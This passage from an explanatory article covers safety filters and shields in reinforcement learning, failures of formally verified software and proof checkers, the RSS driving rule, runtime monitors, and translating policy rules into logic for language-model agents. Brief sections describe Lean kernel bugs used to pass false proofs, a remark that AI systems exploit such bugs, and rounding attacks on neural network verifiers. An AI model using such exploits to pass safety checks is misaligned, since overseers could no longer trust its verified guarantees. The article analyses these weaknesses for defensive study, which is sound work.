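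The researchers trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm, both with and without a filter. Without a filter, a collision ended the episode, which taught the car indirectly to avoid collisions. They also trained it without a filter using constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximises reward within a limit on safety violations. Each method had five runs of 100,000 steps in *Goal* and 150,000 in *Circle*.

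Of the two filters described earlier, the one that simulated a fallback policy (here for up to 100 steps) had no violations. The one that relied on a learned value function had fewer violations than either unfiltered method. Plain SAC had the most violations in *Circle*, and CPO had the most in *Goal*. Filtered and unfiltered SAC had nearly the same final return in *Goal*. In *Circle*, the car with the simulation-based filter learned faster than any other and had a clearly higher final return.

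A perfectly safe policy cannot earn a higher return than the best unrestricted one, so the filtered policy's higher return in *Circle* means plain SAC had not found the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter saved training time by removing fast, dangerous drives into the wall. In *Goal*, where the direct route was often clear, the filter had fewer dangerous actions to remove.

The comparison with CPO is weaker. CPO's network had 64 units in each layer, compared with 256 for the others, and with longer training it matched them in *Goal*. The count of zero violations also excludes the training of the filter itself. The fallback policy took two million simulated steps to learn, far more than the task, and it presumably crashed often. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator, but they could damage a real robot if a team had to train the filter on one.

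### What remains without a perfect filter

The filters in these tests were learned approximations, so the experiments show that the method can work outside the theorem's conditions but don't test the theorem itself. Several of the theorem's assumptions are likely to fail in practice.

Engineers seldom know the maximal safe set and usually have to use a smaller one, but the proof needs little change. If a filter keeps the system in a smaller controlled-invariant set and allows every action that does so, training leads towards the best policy that stays in that set. How much performance is lost depends on what the smaller set excludes. Suppose a very narrow robot has to pass through a doorway one metre wide. Keeping it 40 centimetres from every wall barely affects performance, but keeping it 60 centimetres away makes the task impossible.

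A filter that wrongly approves some unsafe actions can let the system leave the safe set during training. Oh's learned value function had this fault even after the researchers tried several safety thresholds for each task and kept the best. Training may also make such errors more harmful. The learner treats the filter as part of its environment, so a good learner will tend to find any gap that offers a shortcut to higher reward.

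The theorem also assumes that the filter's response depends only on the current state and the proposed action. The predictive filter described earlier sometimes follows a stored plan, so it can respond differently to the same proposed action in the same state. Engineers can satisfy the assumption by counting the stored plan as part of the state, but the policy then has to observe the plan too.

Finally, training has to start in the safe set, so that set can't be empty. If engineers model the wind with a normal distribution, gusts of any strength are possible, and there may be no state from which a drone is certain never to crash. In that case, the maximal safe set is empty, and a filter that bans all risk has nothing to enforce. Engineers can either assume a maximum wind strength and accept that the proof doesn't cover stronger gusts, or explicitly allow some risk.

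### Three ways to write a limit on risk

The most common formalism in safe reinforcement learning is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost to the usual model, for instance 1 for each crash, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected total cost is at most a budget d. With d = 0.1, a crash in one episode out of ten is acceptable. A bound on the probability of failure instead limits the share of episodes that contain any crash at all, and a ban requires that share to be zero. For a robot that can bump into things repeatedly, these rules can disagree:

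| Record over 1,000 episodes | At most 0.1 expected crashes | At most 10% chance of a crash | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crash in each of 100 episodes | Meets it | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Ten crashes in each of 50 episodes | Breaks it | Meets it | Breaks it |
| No crashes | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |

If the first crash ends the episode, the expected number of crashes equals the probability of a crash. But many constrained methods discount later costs, which can make a budget much weaker than it looks. If costs lose 1% of their weight at each step, a crash that is certain to happen at step 230 counts as 0.099 crashes, which is within a budget of 0.1.

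Algorithms for constrained processes often penalise the agent for each unit of cost. They raise the penalty while the agent is over its cost limit and lower it when the agent is under. The agent may exceed the limit for much of its training, and Thumm and colleagues note that nobody has proved anything about how it behaves after training.

A bound on probability is easier to interpret, but it usually applies to one run. If each flight has a 1% chance of a crash, a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day will average ten crashes a day.

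### Why no shield can permit every acceptable policy

When no failure is allowed, a shield can guarantee safety without changing any safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot, in general, do both when the permitted risk is strictly between zero and one. Their proof needs only a small example, which can be pictured as a drone in a gust.

Let the permitted probability of a crash be 0.5. The gust carries the drone to a cell on the left or a cell on the right, with equal probability. In either cell, the drone can land safely or fly on, and flying on always ends in a crash. Three policies matter here:

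| Policy | In the left cell | In the right cell | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Flies on | Lands | 0.5 |
| R | Lands | Flies on | 0.5 |
| Both | Flies on | Flies on | 1 |

L and R are acceptable, so a shield that leaves every acceptable policy alone must let L fly on from the left cell. When the drone follows the policy Both and arrives in the left cell, the shield receives the same history and the same proposed action as it does under L, so it must let the drone fly on. By the same reasoning about R, it must let the drone fly on from the right cell. The policy Both therefore passes through the shield unchanged and always crashes. To prevent this, the shield has to block flying on in at least one of the cells, and then it overrules L or R.

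Heck and colleagues describe Both as a mixture of L and R, meaning that it follows L on the left and R on the right. This is different from tossing a coin before take-off to choose between L and R, which would crash only half the time.

A simple change extends the example to other limits. For a limit of 10%, the drone could crash immediately with probability 0.05, arrive safely with probability 0.85, and meet the gust with probability 0.1. L and R would then each crash with probability 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1, exactly at the limit, while Both would crash with probability 0.15.

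A limit on the probability of failure is hard for a shield to enforce because that probability depends on what the policy would do in every possible future, and the shield observes only the future that happens. This doesn't matter when all risk is banned, because flying on from the left cell is then unacceptable whatever the drone would have done on the right.

### Why a limit on each action doesn't limit the total

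In 2020, Jansen and colleagues introduced a practical probabilistic shield that judges each action separately. It compares the lowest risk of failure achievable after the action with the lowest risk achievable from the current state, and blocks the action if the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a limit that engineers have to tune.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows how the risks add up. Suppose a drone has to make a final crossing with a 10% chance of a crash, and before that it can take two shortcuts, each with a separate 10% chance of a crash. The overall limit is 20%, and the shield permits any action that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk. Before each shortcut, the lowest achievable risk is 10%. Taking the shortcut raises that to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is less than double, so the shield permits both shortcuts. But if the drone takes both, its chance of crashing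 is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which is over the limit. The shield would even permit ten shortcuts in a row, for a total risk of 69%.

To allow one shortcut but not both, a shield has to remember whether the drone has already taken one. Tuning the ratio doesn't solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any setting strictly between its extremes and any overall limit strictly between zero and one, there is a process in which the shield allows a choice that already makes the policy unsafe. For the same range of settings, there is another in which it blocks a choice even though no policy could break the limit. When a completely safe route exists, the ratio test allows no risk at all, because any multiple of zero is zero. This happened in all four of their test tasks. A variant that limits the added risk instead of the ratio avoids this but doesn't guarantee safety either.

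### Shields that keep a running account

Heck and colleagues propose shields that track risk along the path taken so far and differ in their assumptions about the paths not taken.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the policy would have made the safest possible choices everywhere else. At each step it adds to a running total

(probability of having reached this point) × (risk of this choice − lowest achievable risk)

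and it allows the choice as long as the total is no more than the permitted risk minus the lowest risk achievable at the start. This shield never interferes with an acceptable policy. It guarantees only that the choices on any one path could belong to some safe policy, which is a weak form of safety. In the gust example, flying on from the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total, which is just within the limit, and the same is true on the right. The shield therefore lets Both crash every time. The paper's conclusion lists this shield among those that guarantee safety, but its own theorem proves only the weak form.

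The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous choices everywhere else and allows a risky action only after the policy has made enough safe choices to offset it. It guarantees that the limit is met, but it never lets the drone fly on in the gust example, and in the experiments it allowed almost exactly the same share of choices as the zero-risk shield.

A *saturated shield* lies between these two. It is safe, but permitting any additional policy would make it unsafe. In the gust example, one saturated shield lets the drone fly on only from the left cell, and another only from the right. A third lets it fly on from either cell with a probability of at most one half. The three are equally safe, and none permits everything that another does, so the designer must choose which acceptable policies to give up.

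Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no algorithm that computes one in general. They approach one by starting with the zero-risk shield and going through a log of situations and choices one entry at a time. For each entry, they calculate the worst crash probability that the shield would allow if it also permitted this choice, and they add the choice only if that probability stays within the limit. The order of the entries matters because a useless risk early in the log can use up the allowance for a useful one later.

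The shield can also be built while the agent runs, but it must be updated only between episodes. If it were updated during a flight, the drone would get permission to fly on whether the gust had carried it left or right. Each decision would look safe at the time, but together they would permit Both, the policy of flying on in either case.

The next table compares the shields on the greedy agents. Each shield's entry gives the share of choices it allowed, followed by the probability of failure:

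| Task and limit | No shield: failure | Zero-risk shield | Limit on added risk per action | Optimistic shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 2%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 21%, 10.1% | 20%, 10.0% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 77%, 0% | 100%, 47.9% | 100%, 16.1% | 85%, 5.0% |
| Small drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 21%, 0% | 100%, 24.0% | 100%, 24.2% | 66%, 20.0% |
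| Large drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 16%, 0% | 92%, 13.9% | 97%, 58.6% | 74%, 20.0% |

The figures for the optimistic shield come from simulated runs of 50 steps, so they may miss later failures. That probably explains why the shield seems to help in power management while blocking almost nothing. The shields built from logs kept risk within the limit in every test. In the large delivery task, capping the added risk per action allowed more choices at a lower risk, but in power management the same method allowed a 47.9% risk of failure, well above the 5% limit.

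Permitting some risk doesn't always make a shield much less restrictive. For a random agent in the small delivery task, the shield built from a log with a 20% risk limit allowed 72% of choices, the same as the zero-risk shield. One likely reason is that the log-based shield's permissions apply to particular histories, which a random agent seldom repeats. A version that ignores history allowed 81% of the random agent's choices. For the greedy agent in the same task, it allowed only 24%, compared with 66% for the version that uses history.

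In these tests, the shields built from logs used a million steps of the agent's behaviour. The method also requires full knowledge of the decision process, and the largest process tested had about 87,000 states. Heck and colleagues measured how many choices the shields allowed, not how much reward the agents earned, so the figures don't show how the extra freedom affected reward.

### Letting the policy divide its own risk

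The impossibility proof applies to shields that have to work with any policy and don't know what it would do elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by making the policy commit itself in advance. They add a number q to the state, the *safety level*, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. It starts at the overall limit p. Whenever the agent acts, it also has to declare a safety level for each possible next state, under two conditions:

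1. The average of the declared levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
2. No declared level is below β, an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state.

In the gust example, the agent starts with q = 0.5 and can follow either acceptable policy. It can behave like L if it declares 1 for the left cell and 0 for the right, or like R if it declares 0 and 1. To behave like the mixture, Both, it would have to declare 1 and 1, which the first condition forbids because they average to 1.

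The guarantee follows from the two conditions. In a failure state, β is 1, so the safety level must also be 1. The expected safety level starts at p and never rises. The probability of failure therefore can't exceed p, because the failures alone would then push the expected level above p.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if β is exact, the best policy in the enlarged process earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit in the original one. If β is slightly too high, the loss in reward shrinks as β becomes more accurate, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires. An estimate that is too low would break the guarantee. Value iteration, the standard way to compute these risks, approaches them from below, so they used a version that also computes an upper bound.

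In tests on six tasks with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%, the method stayed within the limit throughout training and earned clearly more reward than CPO and a method that penalizes violations. Learning was usually only slightly slower than without a shield. The exceptions were two tasks in which the agent had to cross a field of lava. The unshielded agent immediately settled on the straight route, while the shielded agent took much longer to find a safer one but still reached nearly the full reward.

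Engineers cannot add this shield to a finished policy, because the policy has to learn to declare safety levels. They also have to know every probability that affects safety, though not those that affect only reward. In a version of Pac-Man, the researchers could leave the coins out of the risk calculation, but the positions and directions of the player and the ghost still gave more than 100,000 states.

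## How a system with a valid proof can still cause harm

Every guarantee so far, whether it bans risk or limits it, rests on numbers that somebody had to supply. For the braking car, the most important is the braking strength. With braking of 5 m/s², the filter can let the car coast at 20 m/s until only 40 metres remain. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s². After 40 metres of full braking, the car's speed v satisfies

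v² = 20² − 2 × 3 × 40 = 160

Every step of the proof is correct, and the filter commands full braking exactly when the proof requires it. But on this road the car needs 66.7 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h).

### Four causes, with a case of each

A proof shows that everything the model allows satisfies the specification. The car can still crash for four kinds of reason:

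| Cause | How it could happen to the braking car |
|---|---|
| Unsafe or incomplete requirement | The rule covers only the obstacle ahead, so the car brakes as hard as it can and the lorry behind hits it |
| Wrong model of the world | The brakes manage 3 m/s² instead of 5 |
| Wrong perception | The sensors put the obstacle 50 metres away when it is 40. The filter lets the car coast for half a second, and the car then hits the obstacle at 10 m/s despite full braking |
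| Code that differs from what was proved | The proof is about d ≥ v²/10, but a programmer leaves out the exponent and the program checks d ≥ v/10 |

The categories overlap. One could also blame the wet-road crash on perception, since a car that measured the road's grip could have used the right number.

Some of the best evidence on how verified systems fail comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each had a proof that a computer had checked step by step. The researchers read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and damaged files, and spent more than eight months looking for errors. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate,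 although mature unverified systems have many such errors. They did find 16 bugs in other parts of the systems: two in specifications, three in the verification tools, and 11 in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

IronFleet's specification was incomplete because it did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, and the specification allowed one of IronFleet's sample programs, a counter, to count such a request twice.

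Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. In one test, a user stored a request, and a second user read it and stored a reply. The network then delivered an older message again, which overwrote the request, so a third user could read the reply but not the request it answered.

In Verdi, the running code differed from what the proof assumed. The unverified layer read requests with a system call that sometimes returns only part of a message, and it treated each part as a complete request. A partial request crashed the server.

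In a well-known case of wrong perception, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements with each change, so it never predicted her path correctly. The car had no safety proof, but a proven filter given the same information would have been no better able to protect her.

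Engineers often respond to perception errors with redundancy. If two sensing systems each miss an object once in 30,000 hours, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours, but only if they fail independently. Fog or low sun could blind both at once.

A study that found only two of 16 bugs in specifications does not necessarily contradict the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's claim that virtually all software accidents stem from unsafe requirements. She was writing about accidents, while the study counted bugs in prototypes. The count also depends on what belongs to a requirement. All 11 bugs in the connecting layer arose because the layer did not behave as the verified code expected. If such wrong expectations count as faulty requirements, the share rises to 13 out of 16. A proof also changes the proportions because it removes mismatches between the specification and the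 code, so a larger share of any remaining accidents must come from elsewhere.

### Verified software in 2026

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. Their main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. An AI agent ran 105 million tests with malformed files and found no memory errors in the verified code.

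It did find two bugs outside that code. One was in the code that reads an archive's header, which no theorem covered. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The more serious bug was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program requests n bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. If n is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum exceeds the largest number the machine can handle and wraps round to about 23. The program then has about 23 bytes of space but may write far more into it.

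Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in libcrux, a commercial library that its maker, Cryspen, advertises as formally verified. This is the accuser's account, and it concerns marketing as much as mathematics, because a buyer who reads "formally verified" may not ask which parts the proof covers.

A formal specification of a design does even less to prevent bugs in the code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers still made mistakes when implementing it.

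### When the verifier is wrong

Two of the tool bugs that Fonseca's team found could make IronFleet's verifier approve incorrect programs. Such bugs still turn up in well-maintained verifiers. The agents proved lean-zip correct in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write proofs and uses a small *kernel* to check them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker.

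The disproof was fake, and three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a kernel bug. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same bug to get Lean to accept a proof that 0 = 1. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method would "prove" any safety property. The checker nanoda did not have this bug (Lean, 2026), but Kumar had exploited a different one in nanoda at the same time. A second checker therefore gives less protection against an attacker who studies both.

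Lean (2026) had fixed another such bug days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, the official kernel still accepted another false proof on 1 August.

These exploits require a malicious program, so an engineer proving something about a braking car is unlikely to trigger one by accident. The danger is greater when whoever writes the proof gains from passing the check. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects more such cases because AI systems are good at exploiting kernel bugs.

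A correct kernel can still check the wrong statement. Lean translates what people write into a more basic language before the kernel checks it. The Ethereum Foundation points out that a bug in this translation could lead the kernel to accept a valid proof of something other than what users intended.

Rounding is an additional problem for neural network verifiers. Many proofs treat the numbers in a network as exact, but computers usually store them with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. A network that adds 16,777,216 to an input between 0 and 1 and then subtracts it should return the input, but on the machine it returns 0. An attacker can build a network whose behaviour depends on this difference. In 2021, researchers published attacks of this kind on verifiers that certified image classifiers as robust to small changes. A verifier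 can prevent these attacks by widening every bound enough to include the rounding error, but this makes the bounds looser and the proofs slower.

### A readable rule with a proof: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is one of the best-known attempts at a rule that is both easy to understand and provable. They wanted an alternative to counting test miles. To show statistically that a car's decisions cause at most one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

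RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. It starts from five rules that any learner driver would recognise: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)}

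Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car is guaranteed to brake at a rate of at least b_r, and the front car is assumed to brake at a rate of at most b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

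Let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², guaranteed rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s². The formula gives

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

If engineers assume the rear car can brake at 4 m/s² or more, the required gap is 40.4 metres, close to the 40 metres given by the two-second rule. If the car can guarantee only 3 m/s², its braking distance grows to 73.5 metres and the required gap to about 58.8 metres. A car that keeps the 40.4-metre gap but brakes at only 3 m/s² can hit the stationary car in front at 10.5 m/s.

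When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may carry on for the response time and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The definition of d_min rules out a collision during this manoeuvre, and there can't be one while the gap is safe, so repeating the argument covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rules for movement along a lane in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that there are no collisions.

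RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes at all if everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held. The car can still be in a crash that others cause. If it is boxed in on a motorway, for example, it can do nothing when neighbouring cars swerve into it.

The rule is about as clear as a formal rule can be, so its main weakness is the values assigned to its parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors say that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, b_f, the proof no longer applies and there may be an accident. A very cautious choice would be to assume that every car ahead could stop instantly. In the example, that raises the gap to 65.4 metres, which they think would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to settle the values.

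### Criticism of the rule, the replies and its standing

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a gap in the formula and a larger problem with its inputs. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has better brakes, it could hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is safely behind the front car's.

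If the rear car in the same pair brakes at 8 m/s² and the front one at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres during the response time and another 1.1 before the speeds are equal, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres. The original proof is still correct, because it assumes that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one. However, this condition appears only in the proof, not in the stated result, so an engineer who copied only the formula could easily miss it. Koopman and his co-authors add a second formula for these cases.

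The inputs are harder to fix. Slopes, bends, worn brakes, cold tyres and patches of ice all change how hard a car can brake, and two cars on the same road may not have the same grip. The critics calculated distances for two cars at 25 m/s when the front car brakes at between 0.7 and 1.0 g, where g is 9.8 m/s²:

| Braking that the rear car can guarantee | Following distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
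| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 695.3 m |

A car that always kept the distance needed on ice would be impractical on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hill, and proving safety separately within each. The car then has to work out which set it is in. They accept that this may look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere, but argue that it separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate. This distinction is useful, but if the car mistakes an icy bridge for a dry one, it will rely on a proof that doesn't apply to the conditions it is in.

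This criticism was friendly, since Intel, which was testing RSS with Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast. The original paper had also anticipated part of it by allowing different values for wet roads, ice and snow. Critics of RSS also asked whether it focused more on blame than on preventing crashes. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that the model covers avoiding accidents as well as fault. The fifth rule supports him. In an example from Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, a car has to swerve out of its lane to avoid a sudden obstacle, even if that breaks traffic rules, as long as it causes no other collision.

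In the June 2025 slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) criticises the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk. He compares it to calling food non-toxic when people want it to be edible. He also asks who or what takes over when a vehicle leaves the environment its safety case describes, which a proof limited to that environment can't establish.

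RSS has influenced standards but has not become the general rule for the industry. An IEEE working group reviewed it alongside rival models (IEEE, 2021). The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, covers the assumptions behind such models, including how fast other road users may move, how hard they can brake and how quickly they respond. Weast chaired the group until 2022, when Waymo's Francesca Favaro took over as acting chair (IEEE, 2022).

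The group has continued to expand the list of assumptions. In April 2025 it published guidance on applying the standard, and in May 2026 it published an amendment with more scenarios and types of road user. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting members, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox, but not Mobileye. Mobileye still promotes RSS and says that a Chinese industry standard is based on it.

### Checking the model while the system runs

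No proof can remove every assumption, but engineers can replace a fragile assumption with one that is easier to defend. The methods below all try to correct a wrong model, but they can't be used to check whether the requirement itself is right.

A *monitor* compares the model's predictions with sensor readings. When the car on the wet road brakes fully, the model predicts that its speed will fall from 20 to 17.5 m/s in half a second. The speed falls only to 18.5 m/s, which clearly shows that something is wrong, but by then the car is 30.4 metres from the obstacle and needs 57 metres to stop.

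Before that, there was little to detect, because a car that coasts or brakes gently at 2 m/s² behaves the same whether its braking limit is 3 m/s² or 5 m/s². A monitor can test only the parts of a model that the system is using, while a safety proof often relies on what the system does only in an emergency. Koopman and his co-authors suggest that cars could occasionally exercise their brakes to check them. But measuring full braking strength would require braking fully, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky in traffic.

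With a monitor, engineers don't have to assume that the model is always right, but they do have to assume that the sensors can reveal any mismatch between the model and reality while a safe response is still possible. They also need to know what to do about the mismatch. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle has to notice a change in visibility or road conditions and also work out what it means for safe operation. Learned world models often don't help with this, because they predict what is likely to happen without representing the limits within which a safety claim holds.

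Engineers can also look for mismatches before a system goes on the road. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from the formal model of RSS and uses them to measure how well the model agrees with a driving simulation. It also generates Python code from the model by steps that preserve the proof, which narrows the gap between the proof and the program. Neither step shows whether the simulator is accurate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can give the right accident rate for one driving policy and the wrong one for another, because the second may confuse human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

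### Proofs that cover a range of models

If engineers don't know the braking strength, they can prove safety for a range of strengths and let the system narrow the range as it learns. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a train that has to stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. For instance, θ might be below 1 because the brakes are weak, and φ above 0 because the track runs downhill.

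The shield works with a lower bound on θ, written θ_low, and an upper bound on φ, written φ_high. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can count on slowing down at a rate of at least

θ_low × B − φ_high

The researchers prove once, before the train runs, that the shield is safe for any correct bounds that keep this rate above zero. If B is 5 m/s² and the engineers start with θ_low = 0.7 and φ_high = 0.5, the guaranteed rate is 3 m/s², and a train at 20 m/s needs 66.7 metres to stop. If measurements later justify θ_low = 0.9 and φ_high = 0.1, the rate rises to 4.4 m/s² and the distance falls to 45.5 metres, without a new proof.

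The measurements contain random errors, so a bound could be wrong. The method combines several measurements and calculates how likely the resulting bound is to be false, so the final guarantee is probabilistic. In a second example, the slope of the track is unknown and varies from place to place. A measurement at one point bounds the possible slope nearby, and the bound becomes weaker with distance.

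This removes the need to know exact numbers in advance, but the proof assumes that the equation has the right form, that measurement errors follow a normal distribution of known size and, in the second example, that the slope can't change faster than a known rate. The model also treats the train's θ as constant, and the shield can only tighten a bound. If the train learns θ_low = 0.9 on dry rails and it then starts to rain, the bound becomes false but the shield keeps using it. To account for rain, a designer would need a model in which braking can change over time.

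### Filters that learn the equations too

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) goes further and does not require known equations of motion. It models how the system's state changes after each action using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that fits a curve to observed data and gives a margin of error with every prediction. The margin is narrow close to the data and widens with distance from it.

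The filter works like model predictive shielding, which simulates the backup policy before allowing an action, but its simulation has a margin of error. The filter allows the learned policy's action only if the probability is high enough that the system will then stay safe and, within a fixed number of steps, reach a region where the backup policy can keep it forever.

The risks permitted at each step add up to a bound on the risk of the whole run. If a 1,000-step run may carry a total risk of 1%, each step may carry a risk of 0.001%. The paper reports no safety violations in simulated control tasks.

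The method doesn't need a formula for the system's motion, but it does need a lot of other knowledge. The motion must be smooth enough for a Gaussian process to fit, disturbances must stay within known limits, and the size of the sensor noise must be known. Most importantly, engineers must supply the backup policy and a region where it is certain to work. They must already understand how the system behaves there to be certain of this, so the method can extend existing knowledge beyond that region but can't start from nothing. The condition on the backup policy is also very strict if taken literally. The policy must keep the system in the region whatever the sensor noise, and the paper models that noise with a normal distribution, which allows errors of any size.

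The margin of error can also be too narrow if the model lacks information that affects the outcome. Suppose a car's model learned to predict stopping distance from thousands of stops on dry roads, using only the speed and the brake command. On the first wet day, both are within the range of the training data, so the model predicts a short stopping distance with a narrow margin. To widen the margin in time, it would need an accurate measurement of the road's grip from the car's sensors.

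## From written rules to enforced rules: translation into logic and language-model agents

Filters for cars and trains rely on quantities that sensors can measure, such as distance and speed. Many rules that organisations want to enforce don't involve such quantities. Suppose a company uses a *language-model agent*, a language model that acts by calling tools, such as programs that send email, search a database or change a booking. The company's handbook contains the rule "never send customer data outside the company", and managers want a program to enforce it on everything the agent does.

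### One sentence on its way to enforcement

Somebody has to take five steps to get from that sentence to a working check, and each step can change what the rule means.

1. *Resolve the ambiguities.* A customer asks for a copy of her own invoice. She is outside the company and the invoice is customer data, so the sentence forbids a reply that the company surely wants to send. Managers also have to decide whether a contractor counts as outside, and whether "we have 4,000 customers" counts as customer data.
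2. *Choose the predicates.* A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) needs true-or-false statements to work with, which Tumova and colleagues call *atomic propositions*. This rule could use three: "send" (the tool call transmits something), "customer" (the content includes customer data) and "external" (the recipient is outside the company). The formula cannot take account of anything they leave out, such as the customer's consent.
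3. *Write the formula.* A correct version is G¬(send ∧ customer ∧ external). A writer could easily produce G(send → (¬customer ∧ ¬external)) instead, which also stops the agent from sending an address to a colleague or a price list to a supplier.
4. *Connect each predicate to something a program can measure.* For "external", the program could check whether the recipient's address ends in the company's domain, although this treats a contractor with a company address as an insider. No field in an email records whether the text contains customer data, so the company would probably train a classifier on labelled examples.
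5. *Check every tool call.* The program needs a list of the tools that send something. Email is an obvious entry, but if the list omits the tool that shares documents, the rule doesn't apply to shared documents.

Most research on translation measures whether the formula is correct. For this sentence, getting the formula right may be the easiest part, because it needs only one temporal operator.

### How accurately language models write the formula

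*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its formula is equivalent to the one the user intended. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same behaviours satisfy both.

A formula can be well formed without meeting this standard. Of the formulas produced by the system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% were grammatically correct, and 86.2% were also possible to satisfy and not trivial. But only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so at least two-thirds of those that passed every automatic check were wrong. The best general-purpose model on the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 15.4% after seeing five examples, though it is old and current models would probably do better.

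Accuracy also varies greatly from one requirement to another. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports tests of six language models on 15 requirements. On average, about 75% of first attempts were correct, but the figure for individual requirements ranged from 17% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to how accurately any one rule will be translated. On the hardest requirement, four of the six models failed in all five attempts.

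In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as the correct formula grew larger, as its temporal operators became more deeply nested, and as the automaton for the formula needed more states. The length of the English text predicted success less consistently.

Some sentences have no correct translation. One benchmark requirement reads "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". According to *LTLGuard* (2026), the requirement's meaning remained unclear even with the official answer available.

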